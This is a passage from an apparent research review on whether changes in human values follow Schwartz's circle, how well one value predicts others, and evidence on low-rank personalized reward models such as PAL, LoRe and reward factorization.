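Experiments change one thing at a time, but in a year of ordinary life a person may change jobs, fall in love and lose a parent, and these events could shift their values in many directions at once. Bardi and colleagues measured values twice in four groups of people to see whether the changes still followed the circle. They subtracted each person's first score for each value from the second, then looked for principal components in these differences.

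| Participants | Time between measurements | Variance captured by two components | Value far out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 students at eight schools, seven of them in Germany | 9 months | 36% | None |
| 129 British university students | 1 year | 36% | Achievement |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | 33% | Stimulation |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 33% | The social part of universalism |

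The changes roughly followed the circle in all four groups. In the school sample, the only departures were two pairs of neighboring values that had swapped places. There were larger departures in other groups. For example, among the students measured three months apart, those who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less (correlation −0.26), although the two are neighbors on the circle.

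The percentages are less impressive than they look, since two components of ten unrelated changes would still capture at least 20 percent of the variance. In a sample of about 120 people, they would capture nearly 30 percent because the method picks up chance patterns. The school sample is the most convincing because chance would account for only about a quarter of the variance there. Even so, most of the change in any one value was unrelated to the two main contrasts. Some of this unrelated change is measurement error, which affects differences between two scores more than it affects the scores themselves.

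All four studies also used measures that force trade-offs. Three centered the ratings, and the fourth had people choose the most and least important values from small sets. Bardi and colleagues reply that a forced balance doesn't explain why opposing values, rather than any others, should offset each other. This defense has the same limit as it did for the ranking experiment. Bardi and colleagues also analyzed uncentered changes separately and found similar results, but the smaller samples caused statistical errors.

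A more serious problem is that one event can change several values directly. A first job in a competitive office might make someone more ambitious and also leave them less time for friends, so that they come to care less about their friends' welfare. Achievement would rise and benevolence would fall, but neither change would have caused the other. If researchers measure values only twice, they can't even tell which one changed first.

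In the Australian sample, people who had been through more upheaval, such as bereavement or a change of job, showed more overall change in their values. The correlation was 0.25, so upheaval accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in how much people changed. Upheaval also predicted larger changes in how much people valued tradition, but not whether they came to value it more or less. Bardi and colleagues suggest that some people respond to a shock by becoming more devout while others give up their faith. An assistant that learned of a user's bereavement would therefore have reason to be less confident in its earlier estimate of how much the user values tradition, but no reason to raise or lower that estimate.

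If conflicts between values push people to change, those whose values fit the circle badly should change most. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, with 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries. They used unfolding, which maps people and values together, to calculate how badly each child's ratings fitted the map. For example, a child who rated achievement very high and power very low would fit badly, because the two values are next to each other on the map.

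Children with a worse fit later changed more. The average correlation was between 0.29 and 0.40 when Daniel and colleagues compared each child with the typical pattern in that child's own sample, but only 0.15 to 0.20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle. Differing from one's peers therefore predicted change better than departing from the theory did. This could mean that children adjust to the people around them rather than resolve a conflict within themselves, but Daniel and colleagues say their results don't identify the mechanism.

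Careless answers could also produce this result. A child's random answers will fit the map badly, and the child will appear to have changed by the next survey even if their values haven't. The correlations were lower in analyses of trends over three or more surveys, where one careless set of answers has less influence. But those analyses covered fewer samples, so the difference could have other causes.

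### Direct effects and side effects

In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. Most tried to raise self-transcendence, and the effects were generally small to medium. Russo and colleagues point to three articles, including the one by Maio and colleagues, in which opposing values also changed as the circle predicts.

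In another experiment, 82 German adolescents aged 13 to 15 watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives away his savings and heads for the Alaskan wilderness, while another 72 did a puzzle. Those who saw the film came to value stimulation, self-direction and universalism more, and conservation less. The experiment used a rating questionnaire, so it adds some evidence that opposing values can fall without a ranking task. But the film shows its hero rejecting a conventional life, so it may have made tradition and security less attractive directly, rather than by making viewers care more about adventure.

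The same ambiguity affects an experiment with 179 students in China who were familiar with both Chinese and Western culture. Western pictures raised openness and self-enhancement, while Chinese pictures raised conservation and self-transcendence. Each set of pictures evokes a whole way of life, so it could have changed two groups of values separately. The description of other students in the Cardiff experiment likewise portrayed a kind of person, not just a single goal.

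These experiments show that trying to promote one group of values can change how people judge other values, but they don't show that the rise in one value causes the fall in another. To test for that, researchers would need to raise the same value in several unrelated ways. If stimulation rose after a film, a trip and a written argument, and conservation fell in proportion each time, a direct link between the values would be the simplest explanation. If conservation fell only after the film, the cause would be something in the film.

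A developer can test a particular message and measure its effect on other values without knowing why it has that effect. Predicting the effects of a new message is harder, and depends on whether the values are directly linked. If they are, anything that makes a user care more about tradition will probably reduce their interest in novelty. If they aren't, a differently worded message might make the user care more about tradition without changing their interest in novelty.

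It is also unclear how long these effects last. Maio and colleagues took their second measurement in the same session. Earlier research with a similar procedure found changes that lasted more than six months, but only in the targeted values. Russo and colleagues found just two experiments with a later follow-up. In one, with 58 students, a 30-minute program of reading and writing about kindness still had an effect of d = 0.43 on self-transcendence after four weeks. In the other, participants imagined how it would feel to live up to each of their values. Their ratings of the values rose immediately, but three months later only those for protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. Neither result shows how long a decrease in an opposing value lasts.

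The true effects may be smaller and shorter-lived than these figures suggest, because the review covered only peer-reviewed articles, and journals rarely publish studies of failed interventions. Large events can also change values temporarily. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which the importance young people placed on security rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later returned to its earlier level.

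## What one value reveals about a person's others

When an assistant guesses a user's ambition from their regard for tradition, the correlation between the two values across people limits how accurate the guess can be.

### Predicting one value from another

Suppose scores on both values have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of 1, and the two values correlate at ρ. If a person scores z on the first value, the best straight-line prediction of their score on the second is ρz. The average squared error of these predictions is 1 − ρ². Predicting the average score for everyone gives an error of 1, so knowing the first value reduces the error by a fraction ρ².

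If tradition and ambition correlate at −0.3, a user who scores two standard deviations above average on tradition, higher than about 98 percent of people, has a predicted ambition score 0.6 standard deviations below average. But tradition scores explain only 9 percent of the variance in ambition. If scores follow a bell curve, about 26 percent of users with that tradition score are still more ambitious than average.

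Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so a correlation of −0.3 is as useful for prediction as one of 0.3. An assistant can therefore learn as much from an opposed value as from a compatible one whose correlation is equally strong, as long as it adjusts its estimate in the right direction. With a correlation of 0, it can only predict the average for everyone.

The table applies this to the invented circle of ten values from earlier. The last column shows how often the assistant would correctly guess whether a person is above or below average on tradition. Random guessing would be right half the time.

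| What the assistant knows | Correlation with tradition | Variance removed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbor, such as conformity | 0.42 | 18% | 64% |
| A value two steps away, such as security | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| A value three steps away, such as power | −0.02 | 0% | 51% |
| A value four steps away, such as achievement | −0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| The opposite value, hedonism | −0.30 | 9% | 60% |
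| Both neighbors | | 29% | 68% |
| All nine other values | | 35% | 70% |

### Why nine values explain so little of the tenth

In this example, the two dimensions of the circle capture half of the total variance, while nine values account for only 35 percent of the variance in the tenth, tradition. The second figure is lower because predicting a missing rating is harder than summarizing a full set of ratings that includes it.

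Half of the variance in each rating is specific to that value. For example, a user may keep up their family's funeral customs because they promised their grandmother, and their ambition and taste for novelty don't reflect that promise. Other ratings can't predict this specific part, so they can remove at most 50 percent of the variance. The nine ratings remove less than that because each has a specific part of its own, which makes the estimate of the person's position on the circle less precise. With 100 values spaced around the same circle, this imprecision would almost disappear, but the other 99 ratings would still remove only 48.5 percent. To learn the rest, the assistant has to ask about tradition or watch the user make choices that involve it.

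Centering can hide this limit. If ten centered ratings add up to zero, any nine determine the tenth, regardless of what the person values. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the European Social Survey's 21-portrait questionnaire, recommends using raw scores when several values are used together as predictors.

### Published correlations

Real correlations give both higher and lower figures than the invented ones. The table compares the example with two sources. One is the earlier formula, which only roughly fits raw ratings from 29 European countries. The other is *Value Faces* (2026), which measured the values people showed in 5,869 stretches of conversation from 79 chat logs. The bottom row assumes that all pairs at the same distance have the same correlation.

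| Steps apart on the circle | Invented example | European ratings | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Variance in one value that the other nine remove | 35% | 52% | 18% |

The European figure is higher partly because people who rate nine values highly tend to rate the tenth highly too. If this comes from a habit of agreeing, the assistant has mostly learned how the user answers questionnaires.

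The chat logs are closer to what an assistant would see, but their correlations are across stretches of conversation rather than people. Self-direction, stimulation and conformity each had a rating in more than 94 percent of the stretches, but universalism had one in only 21 percent and tradition in 18 percent. An assistant may therefore often have to infer the values that matter in the opening case.

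Some of what looks specific to a value is only measurement error. GESIS reports that, among 2,958 people in Germany, conformity and tradition correlate at 0.92 after correction for this error. A perfect measure of one would therefore account for 85 percent of the variance in the other. With the survey's actual two-portrait scales, the figure would be about 15 percent. The corrected correlation may be so high partly because the short questionnaire can barely distinguish the two values.

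The corrected German correlations between tradition and the other values in the opening case are −0.36 for stimulation and 0.62 for universalism. So in these raw ratings, how much people value tradition is better evidence of how much they value helping strangers than of how much they value novelty. This differs from the Israeli students, among whom one of the two correlations with universalism was near zero.

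The German figure for ambition is less trustworthy. Achievement correlates at 0.23 with conformity but at −0.25 with tradition, although conformity and tradition correlate at 0.92. Given the 0.23 and 0.92 correlations, achievement and tradition can't correlate below −0.17. At least one of the three estimates must be wrong, so the table can't provide a reliable figure for how well nine values predict the tenth.

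### When transfer does harm

An assistant rarely knows the true correlation for people like its user. If it assumes a correlation of b when the truth is ρ, it predicts bz, and its average squared error is

1 − 2bρ + b².

The prediction error equals (1 − ρ²) + (b − ρ)², where ρ is the true correlation and b is the assumed one. The first term is the error that would remain with the right correlation, and the second is the error added by using the wrong one. Treating everyone as average gives an error of 1, so transfer helps only if b has the same sign as ρ and is less than twice its size.

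| Assumed correlation | True correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.91 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.03 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.15 |

Mistakes of this size are plausible. In their meta-analysis, Steinmetz and colleagues estimated the correlation between opposite points on the circle, with measurement error removed, for each of eight clusters of samples. In the three clusters where the circle fitted best, the correlations were −0.20, −0.11 and 0.04. An assistant that assumed −0.3 would do slightly better than no transfer in the first cluster and worse in the other two. In the mostly Eastern European cluster, the correlation was 0.11, which would raise the error to 1.16. Across all eight clusters, the correlations ranged from −1.00 to 0.62, though Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that response habits inflated the highest figure.

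Mixing centered and raw ratings can also make predictions worse. If a developer applies the centered European correlation of −0.57 between opposite values to raw ratings, where the correlation is −0.04, the error rises to 1.28.

Even values next to each other on the circle, which should correlate positively, can correlate negatively. In *Turkish teachers' values with rational and non-rational truth and teacher emotions*, Ünal, Myyry and Toom (2024) measured the values of 279 teachers and adjusted for each person's average rating. Security is next to both conformity and power on the circle, but it correlated at 0.42 with conformity and −0.35 with power.

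A cautious developer can shrink the assumed correlation toward zero. Halving it keeps three-quarters of the benefit if the original figure was right. If the true correlation is 0.1, assuming −0.15 instead of −0.3 lowers the assistant's error from 1.15 to 1.05.

Transfer that helps on average still makes many individual predictions worse. If the true correlation is −0.3 and the assistant assumes it correctly, about 45 percent of users would get a less accurate prediction than if the assistant had treated them as average. If the assistant used all nine other values from the invented circle, about 39 percent would. The average still improves because the other users gain more accuracy in total than these users lose.

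A language model has no explicit b, but a developer could measure the b implied by its behavior. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a test that could be adapted for this. The test gives a model, Chiron, a record of a hypothetical person, changes three answers one at a time from low to high on some trait, and checks whether Chiron's predictions for three other questions about the same trait also rise. The developer could ask about an opposing value instead to measure how strongly the model links the two, then compare the result with the correlation among real users.

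### From few dimensions to transfer

The case for inferring the rest of a user's values from one domain can be written as five premises:

1. A few dimensions capture most of the variation in people's values.
2. Learning what a person values in one domain shows where that person is on those dimensions.
3. That position determines most of what matters about the person's other values.
4. The correlations in the data also hold for people like the user.
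5. Values inferred in this way predict what the user will want in a new domain.

Premise 1 is roughly true if "most" means about half and the general level doesn't count.

Premise 2 is doubtful when all the evidence comes from one domain. In the invented example, knowing a person's rating of tradition reduces the variance in each of the other nine values by an average of only 7 percent. Planning more religious holidays would give a more precise measure of the user's regard for tradition, but almost no information about their regard for power, which is about a quarter of the way around the circle from tradition.

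Once the assistant knows how much a person values tradition, it learns more about their other values by asking about power than by asking about conformity, the obvious follow-up. Tradition and power together remove an average of 16 percent of the variance in the remaining eight values, compared with 10 percent for tradition and conformity. Power is almost unrelated to tradition, so asking about it gives the assistant information it doesn't already have.

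Premise 3 fails for the part of each value that it doesn't share with others. A model can also miss real connections. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's 19 values from casual conversations. Links between domains sometimes helped it, but it missed other links that seemed obvious to the participants. It also gave contradictory ratings on three portraits about wealth, because it distinguished between having money for the power it brings, being wealthy, and owning expensive things. People who endorsed one of these tended to endorse the others. Cronbach's alpha for the three portraits was 0.60 for the participants' own answers and −0.12 for the model's.

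Premise 4 depends on the country. Rudnev and colleagues found that the correlation between conservation and self-transcendence varies between countries, and using the highest where the lowest was true would give an error of 1.80. But a model that has many of a person's answers may not need to rely on a single correlation borrowed from another country. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues trained models to predict people's survey answers from up to 200 of their other answers. A model trained on data from the whole world matched or beat models trained on a single continent, even on people from that continent.

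### Predicting answers on other topics

Jiang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on premise 5. They tested predictions for 800 people using the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust, migration and politics. For each person, a model had to choose the right statement for questions in 13 categories. The table shows results for the version of the test with simplified answers, such as "agree" or "disagree".

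| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Best model trained on the survey, with 200 answers | 74.7% |

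Even with 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, predicted the person's other answers less accurately than a method that always picked the most common answer. The 200 answers did contain useful information, since a simple comparison with similar respondents reached 73.7 percent accuracy. GPT-4o seems to have lacked information about how common each answer was and which answers tend to go together. So if an assistant predicts better with personal information than without it, that doesn't prove it has learned much about the user, because part of the gain could come from correcting its errors about the average person.

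The benefit also varied by topic. With 200 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 72.8 percent on religious values but barely changed on economic values, from 58.3 to 58.0 percent.

The best of the trained models made about 28 percent fewer mistakes than always guessing the most common answer. But this figure overstates transfer between domains, because the 200 answers usually included others from the same category as the one being predicted. Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer between categories, and found that answers in one sometimes predicted answers in another surprisingly well.

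*HugAgent* (2025) tested this more directly with GPT-4o and four people. The model's predictions were most accurate when it had information about the person from the same domain, less accurate with information from a different domain, and least accurate with none. This order held for all four people in each of five runs. Repeated runs on the same person are not independent evidence, so this is closer to four confirmations than to twenty. The order also doesn't show how much the information helped.

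The relevance of the evidence seems to matter more than the amount, as the invented example would suggest, since two neighbors there provide most of the information that nine values do. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) had GPT-3 predict Americans' answers to survey questions from their other opinions on the same topic. Accuracy was 43 percent with no information about the person, 51 percent with the three most relevant opinions and 52 percent with the eight most relevant. When the model also had the person's demographics and ideology, accuracy was 54 percent with the eight most relevant opinions but only 51 percent with all available opinions, up to 16.

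Demographic facts are weak evidence about an individual's attitudes. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested five of them on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Within countries, the five together had a median correlation of 0.21 with people's answers, or about 4 percent of the variance. Answers simulated by language models were even less accurate, correlating with the real ones at 0.027 on average.

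Predicting the opinions of groups is easier, because differences specific to individuals mostly cancel out in an average. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) trained language models on the value profiles of 28 countries and 100 clusters of similar people, then had them predict each group's answers to other questions in the European Social Survey. The average error was 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for models that received the profile only in a prompt. Because all of these models had the profile, the comparison shows that training on the profile worked better than prompting with it, but not how much the profile itself improved the predictions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test predictions for individuals.

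Even a direct measure of the relevant value may not predict what someone does. In the European data that GESIS reports, tradition correlated at 0.27 with being religious, but universalism correlated at only 0.04 with doing voluntary or charitable work, and benevolence at 0.06. An assistant that correctly inferred the user's concern for strangers would still have very little basis for predicting how much the user will decide to give to the foreign charity.

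## Personalized reward models built on a few shared dimensions

Developers can also look for shared dimensions in the responses that users choose, without a questionnaire. A low-rank reward model describes each user by a few weights on reward functions that all users share. An assistant could estimate a user's weights from their choices between wedding toasts, then use those weights to decide which of two pieces of career advice to give. This works only if users differ along those few dimensions and a handful of choices is enough to distinguish them.

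### How the model scores a response

The usual formula is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here x is a request and y is a response to it. A language model converts the two into the embedding e(x, y), a list of numbers that is often 4,096 long. V is a table with one column for each of the K shared functions, and multiplying the embedding by a column gives the response's score on that function. The list w_u contains user u's K weights.

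Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which measure a toast's references to custom, its jokes and its length. One column of V is (1, −1, 0), which rewards references to custom and penalizes jokes. The other is (0, 0, −1), which rewards brevity.

| | Custom | Jokes | Length | Score for custom over jokes | Score for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family blessing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
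| Comic routine | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | | | | 3 | −1 |

For a user with weights of 0.5 on custom and 0.2 on brevity, the blessing's reward is higher by 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a 79 percent chance that the user picks the blessing. For a user with the same weight on brevity but −0.5 on custom, the difference is −1.7 and the chance is 15 percent.

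Training estimates V and every user's weights together, from the comparisons of many users. When a new user arrives, V stays fixed and the model learns only that user's two weights. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the user makes three choices, in which the chosen toast differs from the rejected one by (3, −1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) on the two functions. At first the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so each choice adds half of its difference to the update. The total is (3, 0.5), and a step size of 0.1 gives new weights of 0.3 and 0.05.

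The model now gives the user's first choice a probability of 70 percent. It has learned that the user probably likes custom, but it has learned very little about brevity because the user's choices on that dimension were inconsistent. Further training steps would improve the fit but would also make the weights grow without limit, since a positive weight on custom alone explains all three choices. Developers therefore penalize large weights or stop training early.

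### Two datasets of people's preferences

Fitting such a model requires a dataset that records who made each comparison. The most widely used dataset of this kind is PRISM, which *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey in 2023 about their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then talked with 21 language models about any topic, something that reflected their values, or something controversial in their community. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

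PRISM has 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, but only about five conversations per person. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so they almost never judged the same pair of responses. If one participant preferred a blessing and another preferred a joke, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked for different things.

The Community Alignment dataset comes from a later study of 15,000 people in five countries, some of whom made many more comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues used English-language data from 200 people who each made at least 50 comparisons, with a median of 225. This makes the sample a better test of whether personalization fails only because there is too little data about each user.

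### Four versions of the model

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each user an ideal point in the embedding space. The closer a response is to that point, the more the user is expected to like it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share. Another version of PAL averages shared functions instead, much as in the formula above.

Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with K, not with the number of coordinates in the embedding. This is the main theoretical argument for low-rank models. But the guarantee for users in the training data assumes that there are at least on the order of the square of the number of coordinates of them. With 4,096 coordinates, that is about 17 million users, up to a constant factor. PAL may work with far fewer, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

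On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 93 percent of the choices of users it was trained on. After ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted 92 percent of theirs, while an earlier personalized method predicted about 55 percent. However, this version of the dataset was constructed so that a majority of users always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one, which gave PAL one strong difference to find. On a dataset of people's choices between images, PAL beat the best earlier model even with a single prototype, which allows no personalization. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions to the raters had removed much of the disagreement.

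Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the formula directly, but require each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, LoRe predicted 94 percent of choices, against 86 percent for a single reward model shared by everyone. But each simulated user's reward was a non-negative mix of ten existing reward models, so the data satisfied LoRe's assumptions exactly. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues report 71.0 percent for LoRe and 62.5 percent for the shared model, with an average of fewer than four training examples per user.

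*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows both positive and negative weights. Each question asks the user to choose between the two responses about which their earlier answers leave the most doubt. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. On PRISM, after each user had answered ten questions, a language model acting as judge chose the personalized responses over the unpersonalized ones 80 percent of the time.

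But reward factorization needs several users to judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM's participants didn't do, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants' judgments. They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to train it. The volunteers then preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77). This doesn't show that the responses suited each individual, because the study had no control in which responses were adjusted to the average volunteer's tastes.

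Luo and colleagues' decomposed reward models use the principal components of the differences between embeddings of chosen and rejected responses as the shared functions, instead of learning these functions from users. For each user, they give more weight to the components that better predict a few of that user's example choices. In one test, the "users" were five qualities, such as humor and scientific rigor, with five example comparisons for each. With the smaller of two reward models, the method was 90 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for a single trained function.

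Random directions, combined in the same way, reached 85 percent. So about 70 percent of the gain came from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them, rather than from the principal components. The components mattered more with the larger model, where the better of two sets of random directions provided only about a third of the gain.

| Method | Source of the shared part | Weights allowed | Answers from each new user |
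|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Learned from many users | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | 10 to 20 |
| LoRe | Learned from many users | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | About 4 on PRISM, up to 50 elsewhere |
| Reward factorization | Learned from many users | Positive or negative | 10 to 20, specially chosen |
| Decomposed reward models | Principal components of pooled comparisons | Positive, adding up to 1 | 5 to 15 |

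### Why negative weights matter

Suppose a model has one shared function, which measures how traditional a toast is. Ana likes traditional toasts and Chloe dislikes them. If the model allows negative weights, it can give Ana a weight of 1 and Chloe a weight of −1. LoRe requires each person's weights to add up to 1, so with only one function, both women get a weight of 1 and the model predicts the same choices for them.

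LoRe can represent Chloe if it also has the exact negative of this function. Ana's weights are then (1, 0) and Chloe's are (0, 1). Someone who doesn't care about tradition gets (0.5, 0.5), so the two functions cancel out.

Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated users who had conflicting tastes. With one shared function, LoRe predicted 51 percent of the users' choices, no better than chance. Eldagla and colleagues' method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89 percent with one function. LoRe also reached 89 percent when it had two functions.

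The number of functions in a fitted model can therefore exceed the number of ways in which its users differ. Each user's K weights in LoRe add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them can vary freely. Representing a single disagreement about tradition then takes two functions, while a model with signed weights needs one. PAL is similarly restricted because it can place users only between its prototypes, so it can't represent someone whose preference for tradition is stronger than that of any prototype.

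### Separating what users share from how they differ

A low-rank model can beat an existing reward model without learning anything about individuals. It trains on new data, so its shared functions may simply be better at predicting what most people like. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates the two possibilities by splitting each user's weights:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

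Each user's weights are the average weights w̄, which are the same for everyone, plus a deviation δ_u specific to that user. Multiplying each part by V gives the shared direction Vw̄ and the per-user term Vδ_u. In the toast example, if w̄ is (0.2, 0.3), a user with weights of (0.5, 0.2) has a deviation of (0.3, −0.1). Setting every deviation to zero leaves a model that treats all users alike, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the per-user term contributed.

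On Community Alignment, the new model predicted 67 percent of unseen choices, compared with 64 percent for the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings. Removing the per-user terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from the shared direction.

The per-user terms contributed nothing at any of nine penalty strengths, including zero, so the penalty on large deviations does not seem to have suppressed real differences between users. Users also did not seem to be divided into groups with opposite tastes. With a single shared function, a user's total weight was negative in only 13 of 1,000 fits, so allowing negative weights, which mattered so much for the simulated users, made almost no difference for people.

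The model also failed to adapt to new people, as the earlier discussion of the elbow test mentioned. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6 percent of the choices of 60 people it had never seen, which no amount of their own data improved:

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy after adapting | Change from the shared direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
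| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

With few comparisons, the per-user term mostly fits noise. With more, the penalty keeps it close to zero.

A null result like this means little unless the method can find personal preferences that do exist. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with the planted disagreement mentioned earlier, which raised accuracy from 0.54 to about 0.83. They picked a direction in PRISM's embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite ones. With just 15 comparisons per user, a direction fitted to each user predicted 88 percent of that user's choices, compared with 57 percent for one direction fitted to everyone.

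They also compared each user's own direction with another random user's. Among the simulated users, the user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero.

The planted preferences were strong, though. The weakest was half the typical size of the entire difference between two responses, and Eldagla and colleagues tested nothing between that and no planted preference. So the experiment doesn't show how small a preference the method can detect. Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own tastes.

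PRISM also has few comparisons per user, and all the embeddings came from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers trained it to judge general quality, so its embeddings may not preserve much information about, say, how religious a response is. The results are strong evidence against large individual differences that are easy to read from these embeddings, but much weaker evidence against large differences between people themselves.

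The shared direction is also limited to what users in one dataset have in common when they judge that dataset's responses. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 60 percent of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the original reward model did.

### The formatting error in LoRe's code

LoRe's published results seem to contradict this study, since they show a large gain from personalization on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with LoRe that explains at least part of the conflict. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model in brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. The unseen test comparisons had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it.

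After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, roughly that of the original reward model. They also corrected the code's reference direction, which should have been the reward model's scoring function but was an unrelated column from inside the network. According to their correspondence with LoRe's developers, the formatting error had affected the published accuracies. The size of that effect is unclear, because Bose and colleagues reported 71.0 percent on PRISM rather than 98 percent.

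With the corrections, LoRe did worse than the original reward model on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of new ones, so it had largely memorized its training data. *One Adapts to Any* also reports that LoRe was 63.0 percent accurate on PRISM, compared with 64.4 percent for a single shared reward model.

### Studies that report gains from personalization

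Several papers from 2026 report gains. To show that a gain comes from personalization, a study has to compare the full model with the same model without its user-specific part, or give each user someone else's user-specific part and check that accuracy falls. Beating a separately trained shared model is weaker evidence, because the new method may have improved the shared part too.

*One Adapts to Any* trains starting weights meant to adapt to each new user with a single adjustment. On PRISM, the method reached 64.9 percent accuracy using the same embeddings as most of the methods it was compared with, half a percentage point above the shared model. The paper's best result, 65.3 percent, came from using embeddings from a newer reward model. The gains were about one point on summaries of Reddit posts, for which each user had provided far more comparisons.

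The method's accuracy on new users rose as they provided more comparisons. This could mean that it was learning each user's preferences, or that the starting weights were slightly wrong for everyone, so anyone's comparisons would help correct them. Adapting the model to one user with another user's comparisons would distinguish these explanations, but the paper's main ablations don't include this test. They instead remove the special training procedure, the emphasis on hard-to-predict users or the mix of functions.

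Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user by a range of plausible preferences instead of a single set of weights. Consistent choices narrow the range, and the model learns less from comparisons on which its shared functions disagree. They report better accuracy than every method they compared it with, including a shared model, on PRISM and two other datasets. Using a range is a sensible response to sparse data, but the method also changes how the shared functions are trained, so the comparison with a shared model doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

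Other tests use artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates a method that continues training on each user's data at the time of use. Two of its three benchmarks assign users preferences for different qualities of a response, and the third builds users by mixing existing reward models. Such tests can show that a method finds personal preferences when they exist, but not that real users' preferences have the same form as the artificial ones.

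*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of personal information, because it compares the same methods with and without a profile of the user. With one language model, profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area, and the largest gain was about 7 percent. This supports giving a model explicit information about its user, but it is not evidence that a few weights inferred from choices would work as well.

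Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative test, inviting 530 of PRISM's participants back two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic version of Llama, one had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, one had also learned a representation of each participant, and one received a description of the participant in its prompt. The learned representations were low-rank, since each was a weighted mix of components that all participants shared.

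Participants rated the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher than the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the personalized model 5.8 points higher. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group of people. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalized model first (p = 0.31). The two models also had different training objectives, so personalization may not explain the whole difference between them.

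The participants' wishes had probably not changed. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The model with a description in its prompt did worse than the generic one, largely because its responses were shorter.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. Given the participant's profile and the four conversations, it identified the participant's favorite model 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69 percent of the time. The simulated users still ranked the models in nearly the same order overall as people did, so such simulations can be right about the average person even when they are wrong about most individuals. This is a reason to discount results that depend on language models simulating individuals,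 including those of Shenfeld and colleagues on PRISM.

Together, these results suggest that personal weights add between zero and about one percentage point of accuracy on the available data from real users. Better data might raise that figure, but much of what developers have called personalization seems to be a better model of the average user.

### From preferred responses to values

Even a low-rank model that predicted individual choices very well would not show that people's values are low-dimensional. The best number of functions varies greatly between studies, and much of that variation comes from the data.

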